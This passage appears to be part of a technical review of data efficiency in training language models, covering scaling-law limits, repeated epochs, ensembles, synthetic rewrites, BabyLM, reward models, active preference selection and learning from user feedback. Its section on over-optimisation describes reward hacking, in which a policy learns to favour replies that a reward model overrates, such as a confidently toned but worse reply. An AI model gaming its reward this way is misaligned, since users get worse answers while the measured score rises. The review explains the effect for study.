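At that point, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, of the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all. Its data term could then be 1.82 times as large for the same total loss, so it could train on less text, *D*′:

$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

*E*, *A* and *B* drop out, so the answer is the same at every scale. Even infinitely many weights would reduce the text needed by a factor of only about 8.5 (Patel rounds this to ten). Going from 5 trillion weights to 100 trillion would reduce it by a factor of about 4.5. The gap to be explained is a factor of at least 50,000.

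The calculation starts from a model with the best balance of size and data for its training budget. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers rarely use that balance, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model was trained on about 170 tokens per weight, whereas the usual guideline for the best balance is 20. By the same algebra, an infinitely large model could match the Olmo model with about 27 times less text. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024 and got revised exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which lower the limit from 8.5 to about 7.

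A more serious limitation is that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models of one general design, trained mostly on fresh text. The formula adds a size term to a data term, so it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with repeated text, using five sizes of model and between 100 million and 400 million different tokens. The larger the model, the more it gained from extra text. They proposed a formula in which size and data interact:

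$$(L - E)^{\rho/\alpha} = A\,N^{-\rho} + B\,U^{-\rho/(1+\alpha)}$$

*U* is the number of different tokens, α sets how fast the loss falls, and ρ sets how sharply the limit on learning shifts from the model's size to the amount of text. They fitted both formulas to the smaller amounts of text and used them to predict the losses at 400 million tokens. The typical error was 0.006 for their formula and 0.031 for Chinchilla's.

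So 8.5 is a limit on what making the model larger can do under ordinary training, and a different way of learning could beat it. The figure also covers only pretraining text. A larger model might learn a new task from fewer examples after pretraining, and the formula has no term for that.

### Reading the same text again

Developers have reason to reduce the text they need because its supply is growing much more slowly than the computation they spend on pretraining. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3 per cent a year and pretraining computation fourfold. The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. Each pass is called an epoch, and a rule of thumb from 2023 holds that training for up to four epochs is almost as good as training on the same amount of fresh text.

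Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more precisely. They trained 175 small models, with 23 million to 361 million weights, for between 1 and 16 epochs. The single-epoch runs showed how much fresh text a model of each size would need to reach any given loss. Suppose a model reads *D* tokens in total, of which only *U* are different, and ends up as good as one that read *U*<sub>eq</sub> fresh tokens once. Each repeated token is then worth

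$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

fresh tokens. In a second epoch this value was between 0.87 and 1.02, so the text was nearly as useful as new text. Over eight epochs it averaged about 0.65 in models that read 300 tokens per weight, and zero or less in models that read only 5. The average fell to one half after roughly

$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

epochs, whatever the size of the model. At 20 tokens per weight, that is about 5.5 epochs. A billion tokens read 5.5 times then do the work of 1 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 3.25 billion fresh ones. Repetition in this case cuts the text needed by a factor of 3.25 and costs about 1.7 times as much computation as a single pass through the larger amount.

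Beyond some number of epochs, the model starts to overfit, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. About a quarter of Chai and Xiong's multi-epoch runs ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. Larger models overfit sooner when the amount of text stays fixed. With a billion different tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. The best number of epochs hardly changed when the text grew in proportion to the model.

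The spacing of the repeats also matters. Training on one part of the text several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same number of repeats across training. The kind of text may matter too, since *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that Microsoft's Phi-4 kept improving for up to 12 epochs on synthetic data.

### Spending computation on a fixed text

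Kim and colleagues studied how good a model could get with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as a person receives by Patel's estimate. With standard settings, the loss eventually rose as they added epochs or weights. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, so a weight stays large only if training on the text keeps reinforcing it. This makes individual documents harder to memorise. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay.

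With that change, larger models were always better, and the part of the loss that depended on model size *N* fell roughly in proportion to 1/*N*. That is an exponent of about 1, compared with 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula, so increasing model size helps more when the training method suits scarce data.

They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called an ensemble. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each reached a lower loss than they expected from a single model of any size. One theoretical explanation is that text contains several clues to the next word, and a single model tends to rely on only some of them. Models trained separately rely on different ones.

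| Training on 200 million tokens | How many times as much text standard training would need | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion weights, strong weight decay | 2.09 | Trained |
| The same method, infinitely large model | 2.29 | Extrapolated |
| Ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion weights each | 3.75 | Trained |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 5.17 | Extrapolated |

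The savings were similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens. If the fitted curves hold, the savings would continue at larger scales, but nobody has tested this with trillions of tokens.

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to use because every member has to run for every token. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this compute by having an ensemble of eight models generate text, then training one new model on that text and the original text. The new model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage. Because it was the size of a single member, only training took extra compute.

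They also continued training a pretrained Llama model on maths text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent across three maths tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion averaged 39.2. This suggests an 18-fold saving in data, but the comparison favours the ensemble. Nearly four of the ten points it gained over ordinary training on 4 billion tokens came from using smaller batches, and the 73-billion-token run kept its original settings.

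Xu and colleagues added a method that hides random words in the input while still training the model to predict the next token. Used on top of strong weight decay, it had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much text. It requires a second pass through the network for each batch, so it also saves data by using more computation. Their experiments also weaken an earlier claim that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, are inherently better at learning from scarce text. With standard weight decay, a diffusion model reached a lower loss than an ordinary one, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the two were close, at 3.48 and 3.42.

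Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, repeated their data many more times. They trained a model with 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate and saving a copy of the model each time the rate reached its lowest point. Each new copy also learned to match the predictions of the one before it, and the final predictions were a weighted average over many copies. After 960 epochs, the system did as well as a reference method would with 12.9 times as much text. An ordinary ensemble already reached about 10 times by the same measure. The 12.9 figure can't be compared directly with the 5.17 in the table, because the reference method was different.

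The system still fell far short of an adult who has encountered a similar amount of language. It scored 49 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. By then, its copies had processed 96 billion tokens, counting repeated passes through the text.

Changing the network's design can also reduce the amount of text it needs. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) compared a standard network with one that feeds its internal results back in as it reads. With a single epoch, the altered network needed 16 per cent less text at 271 million weights and 20 per cent less at 778 million. With three epochs and more text per weight, the reduction at the smaller size was 41 per cent. The feedback uses extra computation for each token, but when the amount of text was fixed and large enough, a standard network needed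 even more computation to match the altered one by training on the same text for more epochs.

### Rewriting scarce documents

A language model can also rewrite a document in different forms, such as an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers. This produces more varied training text from the same source.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, started with 164,000 web documents, or 200 million tokens, and had a Llama model with 8 billion weights rewrite each one up to 32 times. They trained a smaller model on a mixture of originals and rewrites and measured its loss on ordinary web text. Adding the rewrites lowered the loss as much as having 1.48 times as much original text would have, and the gains had nearly stopped by the 32nd version. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised this figure to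 1.64. Inserting explanations of how each part of the original led to the next raised it to 1.80. These gains came on top of those from ensembles.

The Llama model had learned from about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as were in the documents it rewrote. Some of the saving could therefore come from knowledge that Llama learned from that text and added to its rewrites. If so, the human-written data is still necessary, but it is used to train Llama instead of the new model.

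Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, removed most of this help. They trained a rewriting model from scratch on 5 billion tokens, then used it to rewrite those same tokens for a second model of the same size. The only outside help was 7 million tokens of sample rewrites, which a stronger model produced from 1,000 documents to show the rewriting model how to follow the instructions. Repeating the original text alone began to cause overfitting after three epochs. At every model size from 550 million to 3 billion weights, the best mixture of originals and rewrites beat the best result from originals alone.

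A model can learn from its own rewrites of text it has already read, even though the rewrites add no new facts. This may be because a different format makes patterns easier to learn, although a learner with unlimited computation could have found them in the original. For the largest model, rewrites helped with maths and programming at every training budget, but on general question answering, training on the originals alone worked better until the budget exceeded six epochs' worth of computation.

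Roberts and colleagues count the computation used to write the new text as well as to train on it, but not the computation used to train the rewriter. If the rewriter has the same number of weights, *N*, as the model being trained, reading the source takes about 2*N* operations per token, writing the new version takes another 2*N*, and training on it takes 6*N*. A rewritten token therefore takes about 10*N* operations, two thirds more than an original one. As the computing budget grew from 3 to 24 epochs' worth, the best share of rewrites for the largest model rose from 13 to 71 per cent.

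A second experiment, with plentiful text, used a separate model to rewrite documents and trained a model with 22 billion weights on a mixture that was 32 per cent rewrites. The trained model predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 collections, though its training used only about a tenth as much computation. A model trained partly on another model's text can therefore outperform that model. The gains were smaller with a different, stronger collection of original documents.

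### BabyLM

Most of these experiments measure how well a model predicts web text. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests what a model can learn about language from roughly as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winning models from the first challenge beat Llama 2, which had trained on about two trillion tokens, on the challenge's own tests of grammar and language understanding. Some of these tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. The result suggests that models can learn much of grammar from relatively little text, and that most of the trillions of tokens go towards learning other things.

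According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the rules limit the number of words but now allow ten epochs and set no cap on the number of operations. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier and colleagues, 2025) found that entries using more computation did not always do better, so some of the methods made better use of the text. Many entrants tried presenting easier text first, but changes to the network or the training objective worked better.

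The challenge has also tested whether images can make up for scarce text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in the track combining text with images beat the organisers' baselines. If sensory data explains why children need so few words, current methods don't yet use it effectively.

In 2025 the organisers added an interaction track, in which a small model learns from a larger one that can respond to its output and adapt the lessons to it. Some entries beat the baselines, and one of the year's winners used reinforcement learning. The small model stays within its word limit, but the teacher has usually been trained on far more text, so this moves part of the data requirement to the teacher. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from the same workshop, used a teacher to train small models to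 give replies that follow from the previous turn of a conversation. This improved the quality of the dialogue, but adapting how the teacher generated its text added little. For 2026, BabyLM has moved interaction into the two main tracks and added a separate track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

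## Experiments on human preference labels

No program can check whether a week of dinner plans suits the person who asked for it, so someone has to read the plans and judge them. Such judgements are far scarcer than text. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) puts the data used for RLHF at tens of millions of tokens, compared with trillions for pretraining, and describes the volume of human feedback as a major barrier to further gains.

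### How a reward model stretches labels

If people scored the replies during policy gradient training, they would have to judge a new batch after every update. A reward model learns what preferred replies have in common from a fixed set of preference labels, and can then score as many new replies as the developers have computation for. InstructGPT's reward model, trained on rankings for 33,207 prompts, scored 256,000 episodes in each training run. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained a reward model on 600 comparisons, the smallest training set in their experiments, and used it to score 8,192 replies to each of 128 prompts, over a million in all.

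### Over-optimisation

The reward model scores some replies too highly. Labellers judge replies that the policy wrote before training, when these overrated replies may be so rare that labellers never see one. Training then favours the replies with the highest scores, including the overrated ones. As those become common, the measured reward keeps rising while the quality of the replies falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is a form of reward hacking.

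*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies. The base model gives the first two a probability of 49 per cent each and the third 2 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent something irrelevant, such as a confident tone. Suppose that only the third reply has that tone. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst reply gets the highest one. Reinforcement learning with a penalty λ for drifting away from the base model leads to

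$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

| | Probabilities of the three replies | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Strong penalty (λ = 0.1) | 78%, 13%, 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Weak penalty (λ = 0.02) | 14%, 0%, 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With a strong penalty, training mostly moves probability from the second reply to the first, which is an improvement. If the penalty is weak, most of the probability ends up on the third reply instead.

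In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same rise and fall in language models. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion weights, in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model. They optimised with both PPO and best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

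They expressed the gold score as a function of how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. With *d* as its square root, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

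A penalty for drifting from the starting policy, like the one used for InstructGPT, had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score a policy could reach at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all improved with more labels beyond that. Training on four times as many labels gave a substantial improvement, but training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference. In pretraining, by contrast, a second pass over the same text is nearly as useful as the first.

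Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as direct preference optimization, with GPT-4 as the judge. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results too.

Fresh labels reduce over-optimisation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with small models. In each round, a gold model labelled the latest policy's replies to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers retrained the reward model and then the policy. The gap between the measured reward and the gold score narrowed with each round, but the gains shrank after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on the labels from every round worked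 best. Reward models trained only on the latest labels also beat the first round's, so the improvement came partly from labelling the latest policy's replies and not only from having more labels. Restarting the policy from its SFT version each round also helped, because policies that had already over-optimised often failed to recover.

### More labels, collected in advance

The simplest way to use more labels is to collect them all before training starts. An early study, *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), concluded that RLHF benefits less from extra data and computation than pretraining does. In their main test of data, Hou and colleagues trained a policy on more than 200,000 prompts with a fixed reward model, so they added prompts but not labels. Scores on maths and programming rose quickly and then levelled off, although the measured reward kept rising. The reward model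 itself kept improving when they trained it on more data from maths problems with known answers. New problems helped more than additional solutions to the same problems.

The quality of the data matters as well as the amount. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on nearly all the popular public preference datasets combined did worse than one trained on a curated mixture. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), overall performance fell when the share of newly collected training prompts rose from 10 per cent to 20 or 50 per cent. The study attributes this to a scarcity of good training prompts.

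Some preference data costs almost nothing, because people produce it for other reasons. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, into 15 million preference pairs. Reward models trained on more of these pairs got steadily better at spotting deliberately flawed answers, and the larger models also got better at recognising correct ones. Results on tests of subjective preference showed no clear trend. Some of those tests reward a particular style, such as longer replies, and the models became more neutral about style as training went on. Training on the votes first still helped when models were then trained on ordinary preference labels, especially when there were only about 7,000 of those labels.

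Aouad and colleagues worked out how fast the benefit of labels should grow. Suppose the true rewards of different replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of *N* replies is then, on average, about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ better than a typical one. A set of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* replies, so it can't identify the best of any larger number. The distance that the policy may move, measured by its KL divergence *K*, imposes a second limit. Together they give

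$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of replies that are relevant to any one prompt. The logarithm grows very slowly. If every reply were relevant to every prompt, going from 1,000 labels to a million would raise the limit set by the labels by only 38 per cent. The formula also implies that a policy should move further from its starting point when there are more labels, but only in proportion to their logarithm.

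To test this, they had a reward model with 70 billion weights label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained much smaller reward models on them. For each number of labels, they found the highest gold score that best-of-*n* sampling could reach. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this score, compared with 80 per cent for one based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57 per cent for a straight line. A curve based on ln *M* did almost as well as the predicted one, at 99.0 per cent, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The trend also held when noise changed about a third of the labels.

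The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about replies other than the two compared, which is too pessimistic for a reward model that generalises well. It also assumes that researchers choose pairs without using earlier labels. Active learning drops this second assumption and uses earlier labels to choose which pairs to label next.

### Choosing which replies to compare

Google DeepMind's Efficient Agent Team has reported the largest saving in labels so far, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The team started from a Gemma model with 9 billion weights that had been through pretraining and SFT. They used 200,000 prompts for training, on subjects such as writing, programming, summarising and science, and kept 1,000 others for the final evaluation.

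During the experiment, a reward model rather than a person chose between replies. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and its developers had trained it on real human feedback. For each pair of replies, it computed the probability that a person would prefer the first and chose the first with that probability, so it sometimes chose the worse reply.

Each round of training went as follows:

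1. The current policy wrote 16 replies to each of 64 prompts, choosing every token from its five most probable so that the replies would differ.
2. The learner's own reward model produced 100 estimates of each reply's reward. Sixteen replies form 120 possible pairs, and for each pair the program calculated 100 predictions of how likely the rater was to prefer the first reply.
3. For each prompt, the program sent the rater the pair on which the 100 predictions varied most.
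4. After receiving all 64 choices, the program updated the reward model and then the policy, and started the next round with the improved versions.

The 100 estimates come from 100 small networks that share the main body of the reward model and together increase its number of weights by less than 5 per cent. Each network combines a fixed random part with a part that learns from the choices. The random parts make the estimates differ at first, and training brings them closer together on the kinds of replies that the choices cover. Any remaining disagreement shows where the reward model still has more to learn.

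To update the policy, the program takes a reply *Y*, compares it with another reply *Y*′ to the same prompt and multiplies the gradient of log π(*Y*) by

$$p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where *p* is the reward model's probability that the rater prefers *Y*, and ε is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. It then does the same with the two replies swapped. If *p* is 0.8 and ε is zero, the better reply gets a push of +0.3 and the worse one −0.3. With ε at 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, the pushes become +0.35 and −0.25. Without the nudge, performance collapsed after a certain number of rounds. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but also made the final policy worse. A likely reason for the collapse is that pushing a bad reply down doesn't determine where its probability goes, and some of it can go to replies that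 are worse still.

Here too, the reward model lets the policy learn from more pairs than are labelled. In each round, the policy trains on 64 labelled prompts and 64 unlabelled ones, with four ordered pairs per prompt, or 512 pairs in total. Most of these pairs contrast a reply that the reward model scores highly with one that it scores poorly. The policy has to write 2,048 replies for every 64 labels, so the method saves labels partly by using more computation.

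### Why some comparisons teach nothing

One of the prompts asked whether a comment about getting water from lettuce, cucumbers and berries expressed a positive or negative sentiment. Of the pairs that could be formed from the 16 replies, the 100 estimates agreed most closely on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because the two mean the same thing. They disagreed most on "positive" and "Neutral". A rater's choice between those two shows which reading of the comment the rater favours, and training the reward model on that choice could improve its scores for other replies.

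A preference label carries one bit when both outcomes are equally likely, but the reward model can't always learn from that bit. Suppose all 100 estimates give "Positive." an even chance against "Positive sentiment." The rater's choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and seeing the result gives no reason to favour one estimate over another. Now suppose that half the estimates give "positive" a 90 per cent chance against "Neutral" and the other half give it 10 per cent. The average is still 50 per cent, but the choice is now evidence about which half is right. The information it provides is the surprise of the choice overall, minus the surprise that would remain if the right estimate were known:

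$$H(0.5) - H(0.9) = 1 - 0.47 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

Random selection uses many labels on pairs of the first kind and on pairs where every estimate already confidently predicts the same winner.

### The measured gain and the projected gain

Asghari and colleagues measured success by win rate, the average probability that the simulated rater preferred the trained policy's reply to the original model's. The baseline was offline RLHF, in which the original model writes all the replies and the rater compares them before the reward model and policy are trained. With fewer than 20,000 preference labels, the new method matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

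Active choice explains only part of this improvement. Updating both models after every 64 choices also did much better than offline RLHF when the pairs were chosen at random. Choosing the pairs by disagreement improved the results further.

The paper's abstract also mentions a thousandfold gain, which is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate *w* after *n* choices with the curve

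$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

and extended the curves beyond the data. They predict that a million choices with the new method would match a billion with offline RLHF. A million is five times the number of training prompts they had, and a billion is 5,000 times the largest amount of offline data in the comparison.

The projection is sensitive to the exponent *b*. Two methods have the same win rate when their values of (*n*/*a*)<sup>*b*</sup> are equal, so the number of offline choices needed grows as the number of active choices raised to the power $b_{\text{active}}/b_{\text{offline}}$. Going from 20,000 active choices to a million is a 50-fold increase, and the offline equivalent goes from 200,000 to a billion, a 5,000-fold increase. The ratio of exponents must therefore be about

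$$\frac{\ln 5{,}000}{\ln 50} \approx 2.2$$

The gain at a million choices would be 500-fold if the true ratio were 2.0 and about 230-fold if it were 1.8. Nobody is likely to collect a billion labels to test this, but an active run with a million choices could check one of the two curves.

### Other tests of active choice

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier papers on active learning reported needing two to five times fewer labels, on narrower sets of prompts. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), by some of the same researchers, also chose comparisons by uncertainty and needed far fewer of them, but it improved only the reward model, not the language model.

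*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection did no better than random selection on win rates, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The experiments used direct preference optimization on models with up to 7 billion weights, with other models providing new labels throughout training. The active method picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. It had a clear advantage only with the weakest model, where it prevented the loss of general abilities that random selection sometimes caused. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own replies are already varied and relevant enough for a random pair to teach it well. They tested only one selection method. Unlike Asghari and colleagues' method, it uses no separate reward model, and it also picks different pairs.

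*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of choosing two replies to each prompt from a pool written by 30 different models. All the methods used the same prompts, and a language model judged the replies. Training on random pairs with direct preference optimization raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.6 points. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcome, which is close to Asghari and colleagues' rule, raised it by only 1.6. The best new method favoured pairs with a large expected gap in quality and raised it by 12.7. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than models trained on 60,000 random ones.

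The two experiments use labelled pairs differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict DeepMind's. In direct preference optimization, the policy trains directly on the labelled pairs, so it helps if one reply is clearly better. Asghari and colleagues use uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then train the policy mostly on pairs with a large gap in predicted reward. Melikidze and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they trained reward models on the same datasets, the uncertain pairs did about as well as random ones. The uncertain pairs did worse only when a policy trained on them directly.

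### Real raters, prompts and conversations

Every label in the DeepMind experiment came from a single simulated rater with fixed preferences, and the same rater judged the final policies. The win rate therefore measures how well the policy learned that rater's preferences, including any that differ from what people like. Real raters disagree, misread replies and get tired. They also take time to answer, so a method that updates after every 64 choices has to wait for them about 300 times to collect 20,000 choices.

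*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active selection on simulated control tasks. With artificial labels, active selection often helped. With crowd-sourced labels, none of the methods learned to predict people's choices well, and none did better with active selection than with random selection. This shows that success with a simulated rater may not carry over to people, but control tasks are too different from conversation to show that active selection would fail for an assistant.

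Asghari and colleagues say that they left out some details needed to reproduce their results, which makes it harder for others to run the test with real raters. They also list extensions they haven't tried. Their method takes prompts in random order and chooses only which replies to compare, so it may use labels on prompts the policy already answers well. It also compares single replies, so a reply that asks about allergies might lose to one that immediately gives seven recipes, even if asking would lead to a better dinner plan. Asghari and colleagues suggest adding a second model that predicts future rewards from the conversation so far.

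## Evidence from assistants in use

Users constantly react to an assistant by accepting suggestions, complaining, saying thank you or leaving. Developers can turn these reactions into rewards, which saves on paid labelling but doesn't reduce the number of interactions that training needs. Cursor, which makes a code editor, and Meta have both described in some detail how they do this.

### Cursor Tab

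Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. It runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that it handles over 400 million requests a day.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, so a good model must sometimes show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate small model to hide suggestions that scored below 15 per cent, apparently on their chance of acceptance. Cursor instead used policy gradient to train the Tab model itself to hold back. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

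$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when *p* is above 25 per cent, so the model gets the most reward by showing only the suggestions above that threshold. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would move the threshold to 10 per cent. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Policy gradient needs on-policy data, which Cursor can get only from its users. The company therefore releases each new version of the model (a checkpoint), collects users' reactions to it and uses them to train the next one. Jackson and colleagues report that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per update, though users can react only to those that produce a suggestion.

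The model trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them. Assuming the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Most of the gain came from fewer rejections. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

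Tab is close to an ideal case for learning from users. Each episode is one short suggestion, and the user usually reacts within seconds. As in any live conversation, Cursor has no group of alternative replies to use as a baseline, but with millions of requests per update it can average out much of the noise.

### Composer

Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens of interaction between users and the current checkpoint. Cursor converts the users' behaviour into rewards, updates all the model's weights and tests the result for regressions before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. Even with such fresh data, Cursor found the signal noisy and needed large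 batches to make progress.

They don't report how many rewards those tokens contained. If an average interaction took 20,000 tokens, two billion tokens would amount to 100,000 interactions, less than half a per cent of the number of requests behind each Tab update.

Cursor measured the results with A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions and compare what they do. With the live-trained version of Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the code and users were 3.13 per cent less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor does not report how many users were tested or how uncertain these figures are. Latency also fell by 10.3 per cent, and faster replies might have pleased users regardless of what the replies said.

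### How long an ordinary assistant would need

Few assistants have this much traffic. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version satisfies 52 per cent of users, compared with 50 per cent for the old one. The usual standards are 5 per cent significance, which means that a test of two equally good versions reports a difference 5 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent power, which means that the test detects a real difference of the expected size 80 per cent of the time. Each version then needs

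$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4996}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

rated conversations, or 19,600 for the two together. An assistant with 1,000 conversations a day, of which users rate 2 per cent, collects 20 ratings a day and would need 980 days.

| Satisfaction, old and new | Ratings per version | Time if users rate 2% | Time if users rate everything |
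|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 5.5 weeks | less than a day |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 5 months | 3 days |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 | 2.7 years | 20 days |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 | 10.7 years | 11 weeks |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of ratings. Tab receives 19,600 requests in about four seconds.

The calculation covers only checking whether an update helped. The developer also can't tell from a test result which replies to change, so training needs separate feedback.

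A 2 per cent rating rate may be an overestimate. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained the Meta AI chatbot on "Love" reactions, the heart symbols that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies received one. The reward model's training data contained 100,000 of these reactions, which would take about 100 million replies to collect at that rate.

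They then ran an A/B test with a million prompts for each version. The more cautious of two new versions raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7 per cent, from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase was 7 to 187 reactions per million prompts. By the formula above, detecting an increase this small with 80 per cent power would require about 1.7 million prompts per version.

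Developers can get more feedback by looking for it in what users write. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found usable signs of satisfaction or frustration in about 8 per cent of programmers' conversations with an assistant. In the worked case, that rate would cut the time from 980 days to 245. But the classifier that detects these signs makes mistakes, and users who express an opinion may differ from those who don't.

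### Other obstacles to learning from conversations

The calculation also assumes that ratings are independent, but ratings from the same person tend to be similar. If each user rates ten conversations, and the correlation between one user's ratings is 0.2, a test that assigns each user to a single version needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many ratings as it would if they were independent. Han and colleagues treated each prompt as independent, so their interval is probably too narrow.

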